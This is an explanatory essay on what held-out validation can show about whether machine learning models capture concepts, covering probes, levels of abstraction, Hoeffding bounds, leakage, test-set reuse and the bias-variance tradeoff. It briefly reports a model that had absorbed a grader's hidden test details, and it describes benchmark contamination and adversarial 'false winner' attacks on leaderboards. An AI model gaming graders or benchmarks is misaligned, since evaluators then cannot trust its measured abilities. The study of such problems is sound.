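# Whether validation methods can show that a learned model has captured high-level concepts

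## What does it mean for a model to have captured a concept?

Validating a machine learning model means checking its predictions against examples that weren't used to build it. A model that passes predicts well, but its designers usually want to claim more. They might say that a program for sorting photographs has learned what a cat is, or that a program for screening messages can recognise an attempt to deceive. Psychologists have long had the same problem with test scores. An IQ score summarises someone's answers to test questions, and calling it "intelligence" takes further argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply this comparison to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They argue that a score supports a larger conclusion only together with stated assumptions. Researchers study these assumptions under the name construct validity, which is the degree to which the evidence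 supports reading a score as a measure of the named concept.

### Models that learn from examples

An ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote down. For example, a bank's program might flag a customer as risky when the balance is below zero and a payment is more than 30 days overdue (Dalhousie University, *What is Machine Learning?*). A learned model gets its rule from examples that its makers collect, called training data. Each example has an input, such as a photograph or a customer's record, and usually a label, which is the answer the makers want for that input. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs fit the labels.

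A good fit to the training data is weak evidence of anything else. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* notes that a sloping line can always fit the training data at least as well as a flat line, even if the data are random noise, because a flat line is a sloping line with a slope of zero. Designers therefore fit the parameters on a training set, compare variants of the model on a validation set, and keep a separate test set to estimate how the chosen variant will do on future data. Statlect's *Training validation and test samples* points out that some writers use "validation sample" for what others call the test sample. "Held-out score" is a safer term for a model's measured performance on examples that nobody used to fit or choose it.

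When examples are scarce, designers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts and train five times, each time leaving out a different part and scoring the model on it. They then average the five scores to estimate how well the model would perform on new data.

Held-out examples can expose two opposite failures. A model underfits when it is too simple to follow the pattern in the data, and it overfits when it also follows chance features of the training set. In a University of Edinburgh example of fitting curves to points, a quadratic underfits and a ninth-order polynomial, which can bend much more, overfits. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the one simple trick that the whole field depends on. He also reports critics' complaint that models exploit accidental features of the data,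 so good scores give a skewed picture of what the models can do.

### Agreement, readability and use

MNIST is a famous collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Freiesleben and Zezulka put the accuracy of current methods on it at about 99.87%. Does a model with that score have the concept "seven"? Someone who says yes could be making any of three claims:

- Agreement: the model's outputs match the target concept, meaning the concept its designers want it to have.
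- Readability: someone who inspected the model's internals could tell from them whether the concept applies to a given input.
- Use: the model's outputs depend on that internal information.

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines cutting such a network in two at some layer. The part before the cut encodes the input into activations, and the part after it decodes those activations into an output. Engineers tend to call any such list of activations a "representation", but Harding notes that philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for something that helps explain why the system succeeds or fails.

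A small invented example shows how these claims differ. In a collection of photographs, every cat sits on a sofa, and every photograph without a cat shows an empty lawn. Three tiny networks process these photographs. The sofa-only network computes one internal number, 1 if there is a sofa and 0 if not, and outputs "cat" when the number is 1. The cat-unused network computes two numbers, one for sofas and one for cats, but its output depends only on the sofa number. The cat-used network computes the same two numbers, and its output depends on the cat number.

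| | Sofa-only | Cat-unused | Cat-used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | "cat" | "cat" | "cat" |
| Empty lawn | "no cat" | "no cat" | "no cat" |
| Cat on a lawn | "no cat" | "no cat" | "cat" |
| Empty sofa | "cat" | "cat" | "no cat" |
| Can one read "cat" from the internals? | no | yes | yes |
| Does changing the cat number change the output? | it has none | no | yes |

The collection contains only the first two kinds of photograph, so all three networks get every photograph right, including held-out ones. The sofa-only network has agreement without readability, because a cat on a lawn and an empty lawn produce the same internal number, so no one can tell them apart by inspecting the network. The cat-unused network has readability without use, because anyone can read off the cat number, but flipping it does not change the answer. The sofa is a proxy, a different property that agrees with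 the target concept on the available data. Answering from the sofa is a shortcut, a decision rule that uses a proxy and fails when the proxy and the concept disagree.

An investigator who looked inside the sofa-only network using only the original photographs would seem to find "cat" there too, because the network's single number matches the presence of a cat in every one of those photographs.

Real networks show similar gaps. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. These networks divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. The study used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. In the middle layers, overwriting the tokens that covered the objects flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer,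 a probe recovered the count well from the object tokens, but overwriting them no longer affected the prediction. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined a language model's internal estimate of how expert its conversation partner is. The estimate was easiest to read at layer 8, where it had no effect on the output, and began to affect the output only near layer 36. That result comes from one model and 28 base conversations generated by the same model, so the layer numbers may not carry over to other settings.

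A concept can also be readable from a model's internal state when the model's output doesn't agree with it. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe identified the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the model had output a wrong one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result in human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

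Both readability and use need stricter definitions to be informative. Loosely defined, readability is very easy to satisfy. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that on the most permissive view, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, because the two correlate. The paper also notes that the retina's output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Researchers therefore usually ask whether a simple reader could find the concept. This reader is often linear, meaning that it adds up the activations with fixed weights and compares the total with a threshold.

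Harding sets three requirements for a representation: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Her example is a language model that wrongly marks the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain the mistake by suggesting that the model has classed "waltzes" as a verb, but this makes sense only if something inside the model represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation requirement and objects to judging representation by a single task, arguing that if a system represents a property, that fact should help explain its behaviour on a range of tasks where the property matters. The objection has some force, since a network whose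 cat number affected only one answer would have a rather limited concept of a cat.

### Levels of abstraction

A model can also describe the right thing at the wrong level of abstraction, with too much or too little detail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates levels with training algorithms. "Stochastic gradient descent" names a broad way of adjusting parameters. "Adam" names a version with a particular schedule of updates, and a working implementation of Adam must also specify details such as the size of its steps. All three descriptions can be true of the same run of a computer.

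What makes a coarse description true of a detailed system, as opposed to a convenient story about it? The answer of Geiger and colleagues is that the two must respond alike to interference. Let L be the detailed system and H the coarse one. Let i be some intervention on L, such as forcing a unit to a fixed value, and ω(i) the matching intervention on H. Let τ translate detailed states into coarse ones. Then the requirement is

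τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

If we intervene on the detailed system, run it, and translate the result into the coarse system's terms, we get what the coarse system produces under the matching intervention.

Their example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The task is to look at two pairs of shapes and say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. The coarse description has three checks: whether the first two shapes are the same, whether the second two are the same, and whether those answers match. A small hand-built network can carry out the first check with two units that compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are numbers standing for the first two shapes. Inputs of 1 and 1 give outputs of 0 and 0, while inputs of 1 and 0 give 1 and 0. The outputs are equal exactly when the shapes are the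 same, so the two units together represent "the first two are the same", though neither does so alone. In earlier work on a network that had learned the task from examples, Geiger and other colleagues found no groups of units that matched the checks. The three-check structure appeared only after they rotated the coordinates of a layer.

### Three stances and a kitchen

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the best-known account of levels for describing things that act. It considers how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would be hopeless in practice, though possible in principle. Only the physical stance, however, can predict a breakdown. From the design stance, the player would rely on what each part is for and assume that the parts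 work. This stance has its own levels, since the parts might be transistors, multipliers or whole routines that generate strategies. From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as having information and goals, and works out the most rational move given both. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for their own designers to predict except from the intentional stance.

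He did not think that any one stance is the true one. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. *Making the "stance" explicit*, an online essay, warns that people cause confusion when they don't say which stance they are taking. "GPT is just a text predictor" is correct from the design stance, because its makers built it to predict text, but the word "just" adds the claim that no other description could be useful.

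Now suppose that a person is moving about a kitchen, and three models predict the next move.

The muscle model uses the tension in each muscle and the angle of each joint to predict where the limbs will be a moment later. The habit model is a table, compiled from previous mornings, of how often each action followed every other action. For example, it might show that "switches kettle on" came after "fills kettle" nine times in ten. The goal model uses the goal "make tea" and some facts about the kitchen, such as where the mugs are, to predict whichever action makes progress toward that goal.

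On an ordinary morning, when the person has filled the kettle and reaches for the switch, all three models may be right. The muscle model belongs to the physical stance and the goal model to the intentional stance. The habit model fits the design stance only loosely, but Dennett allows for something like it. He writes that an observer with enough evidence about someone's patterns of response can fall back on "a species of design stance" when that person proves too unpredictable to treat as rational.

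Suppose someone moves the mugs to another shelf. The habit model still predicts a reach towards the old shelf, while the goal model predicts a reach towards the new one if the person knows about the move. The goal model must therefore now represent what the person believes as well as what they want.

Even if the goal model predicts very well, that does not show that the person's brain contains anything like an entry reading "make tea". According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett's later work, he thought it beyond serious doubt that talk of beliefs and desires captures a real pattern in behaviour, but he left open the separate empirical question of whether a matching pattern in the brain produces that behaviour.

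### Concepts without labels

How far we can check a model against a concept depends on whether the concept comes with labels. "Cat" does, because people seldom disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat, and in a hard case someone could in principle find the animal.

Two careful readers can disagree about whether an online comment is "toxic" without either misusing the word. The label in the dataset then records a majority vote or a written policy, and a perfect held-out score would show that the model's predictions match that vote or policy.

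Intent has no label of this kind. It is a latent variable, which nobody observes directly, so a person's intent must be inferred from their actions and reports. Someone who fills a kettle may want tea, coffee, a hot-water bottle, or an excuse to leave the room. Asking them helps only partly, because someone who wanted an excuse would also say "I'm making tea", and people are sometimes wrong about their own motives. An annotator could watch a recording and label the intent, but they would be inferring it from the same actions and reports, so a model's score against those labels would measure its agreement with the annotator's guesses.

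Dennett's account suggests why more footage does not simply remove the difficulty. Observers can ascribe beliefs and desires only together, using each to interpret the other. A person who opens an empty cupboard may want a mug and believe the mugs are in there, or may want biscuits and believe the biscuits are in there. If observers change the desire they ascribe, they can adjust the belief so that the action fits as well as before. Dennett called this circularity "no accident". In his example of unfamiliar creatures on another planet, observers can base their ascriptions only on what the creatures need to survive, the regularities in their behaviour, and an assumption that natural selection has designed them well. How much such considerations can settle about a particular person's intent is itself a difficult question.

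Philosophers disagree about what would make an inference about intent correct. A realist about belief and desire holds that there is an internal fact of the matter, which a good enough science of the brain could find. Dennett held that having a belief just means being a system whose behavior is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief. Neither view yet gives researchers known correct answers against which to check an inference. Researchers can record every activation in an AI system, which nobody can do with a person, but they have no labels showing which activations amount to an intention to deceive.

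A held-out score measures how well a model agrees with the labels on examples like those its designers already have. For some of the most important concepts, there are no labels to score against. Designers often want to know whether the model uses the concept they had in mind, at the level of detail they intended. How much can validation tell them about this, and what other evidence would they need?

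## What does a good held-out score establish?

A held-out score is an estimate of how often a model would be wrong across all the inputs that might come from the same source. Statisticians call this quantity the model's risk, or expected error. For a model f, it is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Here X is an input drawn at random from a distribution D, which specifies how often each kind of example occurs, and Y is its label. The loss ℓ is the penalty for answering f(X) when the label is Y, and E is the average over D. For a classifier, the penalty is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. The held-out score is the average loss over the n test examples.

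The risk is specific to one label, one loss and one distribution. Under the usual loss, mistaking a cat for a dog is as bad as mistaking it for a lorry. Because the risk is an average, it can also be low when the model fails on every example of one kind. If 1% of the photographs show cats in poor light, a model can get all of those wrong and still have an accuracy of 99%.

### Hoeffding's bound

How far can the measured error R̂(f) be from the true error R(f)? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives an answer for a model that its designers settled on before they saw the test examples:

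P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n).

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε. With n = 10,000,

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.689 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136.

If a model's measured accuracy is 97%, its true accuracy is therefore estimated to lie between about 95.6% and 98.4%, and intervals calculated this way miss the true accuracy for at most one test set in twenty. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Because the inequality holds for every distribution, it is a little conservative. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) used an exact interval for proportions and got a margin of at most one percentage point with the same number of examples.

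Testing several models on the same examples makes it more likely that at least one score will be misleading by chance. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) accounts for this by multiplying the right-hand side of the bound by the number of models. For 1,000 models, all chosen in advance, the margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 points.

### Independent draws from the right distribution

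The bound requires n independent draws, which can be hard to count. Around 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten characters, 36 from each of 50 people. Another researcher, Woody Bledsoe, trained a program on the characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other 10. Hardt and Recht think this may have been the first split into training and test data.

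Bledsoe's test set had 360 characters, which would give a margin of about 7 points if they were independent draws. But they came from ten writers, and a program that reads someone's handwriting poorly may get most of that person's characters wrong. Treating the writers as the independent draws gives a margin of 43 points. The real uncertainty was probably between the two, depending on how much the writers differed. Shuffling the characters before splitting them would have put the same people in the training and test sets, and the score would then have estimated performance on writers in the training set.

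The draws must also come from the distribution the designers care about. The University of Edinburgh notes call this "a big assumption, that's usually wrong". If the distribution changes, an old score still estimates the risk on the old distribution well, but Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee for the new one.

### Leakage

Leakage means a model can use information during the test that it shouldn't have. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in hundreds of machine learning papers across many fields. In the simplest case, the test examples are in the training data and the model can store the answers. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained image classifiers directly on the test data as a check on their experiments in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), and every design scored 100% on that data.

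This is a serious problem for language models, because the huge collections of text they learn from may include benchmarks, the shared datasets that researchers use to compare models. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small language models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored close to the uncontaminated ones, and at around 100 copies the scores jumped to the maximum. Accuracy fell to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the problems, and also when they kept the wording but changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and a bigger one might learn something useful from leaked solutions as well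 as memorising them.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test items in four public base models, which are language models that have had only their first, general stage of training. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and the reference answer. One model reproduced a spelling mistake from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The experimenters then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

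| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE went from first place to last. The adjusted averages aren't estimates of true accuracy, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorized, and the strict matching rule misses paraphrases. But they show that the original ranking can't be accepted as it stands.

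Models can also learn the grader's rules. In the same work, Kimi-K3.1-Pro had to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the experimenters asked it to list its instructions, it gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests.

### Repeated use of one test set

A test set can lose its value even if nobody leaks it. If a team repeatedly tests a model, changes it and keeps whatever raises the score, each new version depends on the test examples through the earlier scores.

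Hardt and Recht use a yes-or-no task to show how much reusing a test set can inflate a score. Someone submits k programs that guess at random, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. With 1,000 programs and 10,000 test examples, a rough calculation gives the vote about 57% on the test set, but it would get 50% on new data. In general, the error from this kind of reuse can grow like √(k/n), where n is the number of test examples, while for models chosen in advance it grows only like √((log k)/n).

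By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, for almost ten years. To test whether this had inflated the scores, Recht and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than sampling error could explain.

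The remaining explanations were that the models had adapted to the old test images or that the new images came from a slightly different distribution. The newest models lost the least accuracy, which counts against adaptation, because they had benefited from the most tuning and should have lost the most. On ImageNet, new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model at 60% lost 13.6 points and a model at 80% lost 11.4. The models' ranking hardly changed. When the researchers used only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly, so they concluded that the new test images were slightly harder.

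*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found a flaw in how the new ImageNet set was matched to the old one. The replicators tried to match the two sets on how often annotators agreed that an image showed its label. They had only a noisy estimate of this frequency for each image, so two sets with matching estimates could still differ in their true frequencies.

Competition results are similarly reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants see a public ranking while they work and a fresh test set determines the final one. Individual entrants can still fall sharply in the final ranking. The University of Edinburgh notes describe one who held second place in the public ranking but finished below one of the supplied baselines.

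Hardt and Recht offer two partial explanations for why reusing the test set did so little harm. Models tend to make similar mistakes, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer different attempts. Researchers also tend to respond only to clear improvements on the best result so far, which limits how much they learn about the test set.

More recently, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and compared choosing their settings on a validation set with choosing them directly on the test set. In 48.3% of the CIFAR-10 runs, the two methods did equally well, nearly always because they picked the same settings. Across three of the benchmarks, the average gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model design and benchmark. This suggests that modest tuning on a test set does little harm, but each run tried only 30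 random settings, far fewer than researchers try over years of work on one benchmark.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) gives a reason to worry about language-model benchmarks in particular. These often report scores on many tasks, so a submission can be the best at something without setting an overall record, and each such result reveals more about the test set. The researchers attacked four benchmarks with programs that sent each question to one of two language models, then used the feedback to combine the programs. They counted a "false winner" whenever the combined program came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 48.5% of trials on average when the attacker saw only new overall records, and in 95.2% when the attacker saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. These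 were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and the researchers leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

### Sound labels

Even a perfect estimate of risk measures only how much a model disagrees with the labels. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program scored MATH's own reference solutions at about 70%, so a model that reproduced all of them would have appeared to fail nearly a third of the test.

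In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) point out that a majority vote among annotators discards information about how much they disagreed. They add that datasets may reduce a complicated target, such as academic success, to a few measurements that favour some groups over others.

Random labelling mistakes mostly make a good model look worse than it is. Systematic mistakes can do more damage because a model can learn them. If annotators label every lynx "house cat", a model raises its score by doing the same.

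### The agreement bound

Even if all the conditions hold and we have as much data as we like, there is a limit to what we can learn from the score.

Let f and g be two rules for labelling inputs, and let e be the share of the distribution D on which they give different answers. Wherever they agree, they are both right or both wrong. So f can beat g only on inputs where they differ:

accuracy(f) − accuracy(g) ≤ P(f is right and g is wrong) ≤ P(f ≠ g) = e.

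Swapping f and g gives the same limit in the other direction, so their accuracies differ by at most e. If f is the target concept and g is a proxy that always agrees with it on D, then e = 0 and the accuracies are identical. More data from D makes the estimate of that accuracy more precise, but it can't distinguish the two rules. In the earlier example of cats on sofas and empty lawns, the sofa-only network would still score the same as the network that used its cat number after a million more photographs of the same two kinds.

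Suppose the proxy is slightly imperfect, so that one photograph in a thousand shows either a cat away from a sofa or a sofa without a cat, and that all the labels are correct. The cat rule is then 100% accurate and the sofa rule 99.9%. A test set of 10,000 photographs will contain about ten on which the rules disagree, and the chance that it contains none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

So the test set almost certainly contains the evidence, and someone who has thought of the sofa rule can find those ten photographs and check them. Anyone looking only at the overall accuracy will probably miss the problem, because the gap is 0.1 points and Hoeffding's margin is 1.4. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million examples. Real models also make ordinary mistakes. A model with 97% accuracy gets 300 of the 10,000 photographs wrong, and ten errors caused by sofas would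 be easy to overlook among them.

Suppose someone applies both rules to a new collection in which half the photographs show cats outdoors or empty sofas. The cat rule still gets 100%, but the sofa rule gets 50%. This doesn't contradict the bound, because e was 0.1% on the old distribution and is 50% on the new one. Designers who suspect a particular shortcut can build a test set from such cases.

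### What a good score rules out

A good score is still strong evidence against many other explanations. For example, a model might get 97% on 10,000 new images of handwritten digits, with all ten digits equally common and all the conditions above satisfied.

Neither luck nor memorisation of the training set can explain the score. Random guessing would get about 10%, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of it reaching 97% is below exp(−15,000). A program that had memorised the training images and guessed on everything else would do no better on fresh images.

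The comparison with chance needs a sensible baseline. Hardt and Recht describe a model that predicts from old US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. It is about 85% accurate overall and nearly 93% accurate for women, but almost all the women in the data earn less than $50,000, so answering "no" for every woman would also score very well.

The digit score also rules out any rule that differs from the labels on more than 4.4% of the distribution, because the model's true accuracy is at least 95.6% at 95% confidence. Reading every 1 as a 7, for example, would get 10% of the images wrong, so the model isn't doing that. But if 1% of the images are sevens with a bar through the stem, the model may be getting all of them wrong.

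Designers don't need to understand how the model works to get all this. According to *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, theoretical guarantees given before testing might require trillions of examples for a deep neural network, though such networks often generalise well from thousands. A test set of 10,000 examples gives the same 1.4-point margin for a network of any size.

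## Does the bias-variance tradeoff pick out the right level of abstraction?

The bias-variance tradeoff is the usual explanation of how a model can be too simple or too complicated for its data. As a model becomes more flexible, the part of its expected error due to bias tends to fall, while the part due to variance tends to rise. Descriptions of people can also be too coarse or too detailed, but this similarity may not mean that validation would find the level of abstraction at which people understand one another.

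### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose the label for an input x is Y = f(x) + ε. Here f(x) is the average label for inputs like x, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Designers draw a training set at random and fit a model, whose prediction is f̂(x). A different training set would have led to a different prediction, so let f̄(x) be the average prediction over all training sets of the same size. The error on a new example is then

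Y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f̂(x)].

To get the expected squared error, we square this and take the average. The noise and the last bracket each average to zero and are independent of each other, and the middle bracket is a fixed number, so all the cross terms vanish. This leaves

E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + [f(x) − f̄(x)]² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²].

These terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Suppose the true average is 10, the noise variance is 1, and three equally likely training sets lead to predictions of 7, 8 and 9. The average prediction is 8, so the squared bias is 4. The variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, so the three terms add up to an expected squared error of about 5.67. Calculating the error directly gives the same result, since the squared distances from 10 are 9, 4 and 1, which average about 4.67, and the noise adds 1.

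More data helps with high variance but not with high bias. EPFL's *error decomposition*, a teaching page from the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data, which has high bias that a larger training set won't fix. A larger training set will help a degree-10 polynomial fitted to 20 points, which has high variance. *Overfitting*, a section of an online AI textbook, separates two sources of bias. A model family may contain nothing close to the truth, or it may contain a good rule that the learning algorithm fails to find.

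Hoeffding's bound applies to the error of one fitted model. The expected error in the bias-variance tradeoff also averages over the training sets that the designers might have drawn, as UBC's *Estimating Risk and Test Error* explains. A held-out score is a single total for one fitted model, so designers can't use it to measure bias and variance separately.

### The analogy with levels of description

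Underfitting shows up mostly as bias and overfitting mostly as variance, so making a model more flexible tends to lower bias and raise variance. Neal, a machine learning researcher, quotes Stuart Geman and colleagues' 1992 summary: "The price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." On this view, test error plotted against flexibility is U-shaped, and validation finds the flexibility at which that error is lowest.

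The same tradeoff arises when an observer uses a recording of a person in a kitchen to infer what the person wants. The observer could conclude that the person wants to raise their left hand by two centimetres at 7:42 on this particular Tuesday, which fits the recording perfectly but doesn't help predict what they will do on any other day. Another observer could conclude that the person only ever wants money, which explains almost nothing people do in a kitchen. "Wants tea" is more general than the first description and more specific than the second. If the first overfits and the second underfits, validation might select "wants tea".

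"Overfitting" has several meanings, though. Teaching slides from HLRS, a computing centre in Stuttgart, list six from the literature, including failing to generalise, fitting noise, and fitting the training data exactly. None of them means describing something in more detail than people normally would. A muscle model that predicts tomorrow's movements well doesn't overfit in any of the usual senses, however strange its description seems to people.

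A more detailed model can also be less flexible than a more abstract one. A physical model of a swinging arm might need only a few masses and lengths, while a model of goals might need thousands of numbers to cover everything a person could want and believe. So even if validation found the right number of parameters, we couldn't tell from that number whether the model described muscles or goals.

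### The kitchen with numbers

The analogy is most plausible when the more detailed model also has more parameters. For example, two models might predict how many seconds someone making tea will pause before their next action. The coarse model has one parameter, the average pause of a person making tea. The fine model has 51 parameters, the average pause for each of 51 equally common postures.

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the true average for a posture typically differs from the overall average by a tenth of a second. The coarse model has a squared bias of 0.1², or 0.01, and the fine model has none. An average of n observations has a variance of 1/n. The fine model divides the same observations among 51 postures, so each of its averages uses n/51 of them and has a variance of about 51/n.

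Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the expected errors are

coarse: 0.01 + 1/n
fine: 51/n.

| Training examples | Coarse model | Fine model | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.051 | coarse |
| 5,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0102 | equal |
| 100,000 | 0.01001 | 0.00051 | fine |

With 1,000 recordings, validation would favour the description in terms of making tea, and with 100,000 it would favour the one in terms of posture. Only the amount of data differed between the two cases. The person wanted tea in both, and the observers had the same concept of wanting tea.

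The switch point also depends on the noise. It falls where the coarse model's squared bias equals the fine model's extra variance, which here is at n = 50σ²/0.01. If a better stopwatch reduced the noise variance from 1 to 0.25, the switch would move from 5,000 examples to 1,250, but the right level for describing a person presumably doesn't depend on the quality of the stopwatch.

Validation works as intended here. At each sample size, it can identify the better predictor with fairly little held-out data. A rough calculation suggests that about 600 held-out examples would separate the two models in the first row of the table, and about 1,900 in the last. But this only shows which model will predict best when trained on that much data, and the analogy requires validation to show which model is at the right level of abstraction.

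### Selecting a predictor and selecting the truth

The fine model in this example is true in the statistician's sense, because some setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. With 1,000 examples, the false model still predicts better. A simpler, wrong model can predict better when data are scarce or noisy, and Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) treats explanation and prediction as separate aims for this kind of reason.

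Statisticians have different tools for the two aims. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both score a model by its fit to the training data plus a charge for its parameters. If L is the highest likelihood the model can give the data and k is its number of parameters, then

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k
BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n,

and the lower score wins. AIC aims at good prediction. BIC aims to find the true model, and if that model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as the data grow.

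In the kitchen example, the fine model's −2 ln L is lower than the coarse model's by about 0.01n + 50 on average. The 0.01n comes from real differences between postures, and the 50 comes from fitting noise. AIC's penalty for the 50 extra parameters is 100, so it switches to the fine model at n = 5,000, which is also where the fine model starts to predict better. BIC's penalty is 50 ln n, so it doesn't switch until about n = 49,000. BIC is guaranteed to select the true model only as n approaches infinity, and with 20,000 examples it would select the coarse model, which is false and predicts worse.

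AIC has the opposite weakness. If someone adds a parameter for whether the date is even, which has no effect on anyone's pauses, AIC will keep it about 16% of the time, no matter how large the sample is. BIC will keep it about 0.9% of the time with 1,000 examples and 0.07% with 100,000.

Yuhong Yang's *Can the Strengths of AIC and BIC Be Shared?* (2005) proved that no criterion can fully combine the strengths of AIC and BIC. Any criterion that is certain to find the true model in the long run must, in the worst case, reach accurate predictions more slowly than the best methods. So even when there is one true model, designers may have to choose between finding it and predicting as well as possible.

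### Several true descriptions

There may also be no single true model, since descriptions at different levels can be true together. In the kitchen example, the coarse model is wrong as a claim about every posture, but "people making tea pause for three seconds on average" may still be correct. The model's squared bias of 0.01 measures how far it is from the answer to a more detailed question, which doesn't make the coarser statement false. If both descriptions were true at their own levels, a criterion that reliably found the true model couldn't choose between them.

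Geiger and colleagues' intervention test would be a better check on a coarse description. An ordinary held-out set contains no interventions, only records of what happened on other mornings, so a description could pass validation and still fail that test.

### What the model has to predict

The best level also depends on what the designers want to predict. Suppose a muscle model predicts the position of a hand with a squared error that grows by 1 square centimetre for every second ahead. A goal model predicts only that the hand will end up near the finished mug of tea. One second ahead, the muscle model is typically off by 1 centimetre, and the goal model might be off by 30. Five minutes ahead, when the tea is ready, the muscle model is typically off by about 17 centimetres, and the goal model might be off by only 10.

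Both models would have been validated properly on the same person and the same morning, but a different one would have won each time. Shalizi (2016), in *Evaluating Statistical Models*, says that statistical models can be used to summarise data, to predict and to simulate. A model can suit one use and not another, and even within prediction, the choice of what to predict can determine in advance which model wins.

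Designers might therefore try to get a goal-level model by training it to predict goal-level outcomes, such as whether there will be a mug of tea on the table in five minutes. This is sensible, but the designers would be choosing the level themselves by choosing the target. It also wouldn't guarantee that the model used the concept of a goal, since a table of habits could predict the tea just as well on most ordinary mornings.

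### Double descent

In many large neural networks, no intermediate amount of flexibility is best, although the argument so far has assumed that one is. The abstract of a talk at the University of Arizona contrasts the classical advice to balance underfitting against overfitting with the practice of training very rich models until they fit the training data exactly. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) pointed to results in which test error kept falling as networks became wider.

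In other cases, the test error falls, rises, and then falls again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent. The peak tends to come near the size at which the model can only just fit every training example. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, an online essay, credits the discovery to Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back at least to work by Manfred Opper and others in 1989. The essay also describes conditions under which adding training data increases test loss.

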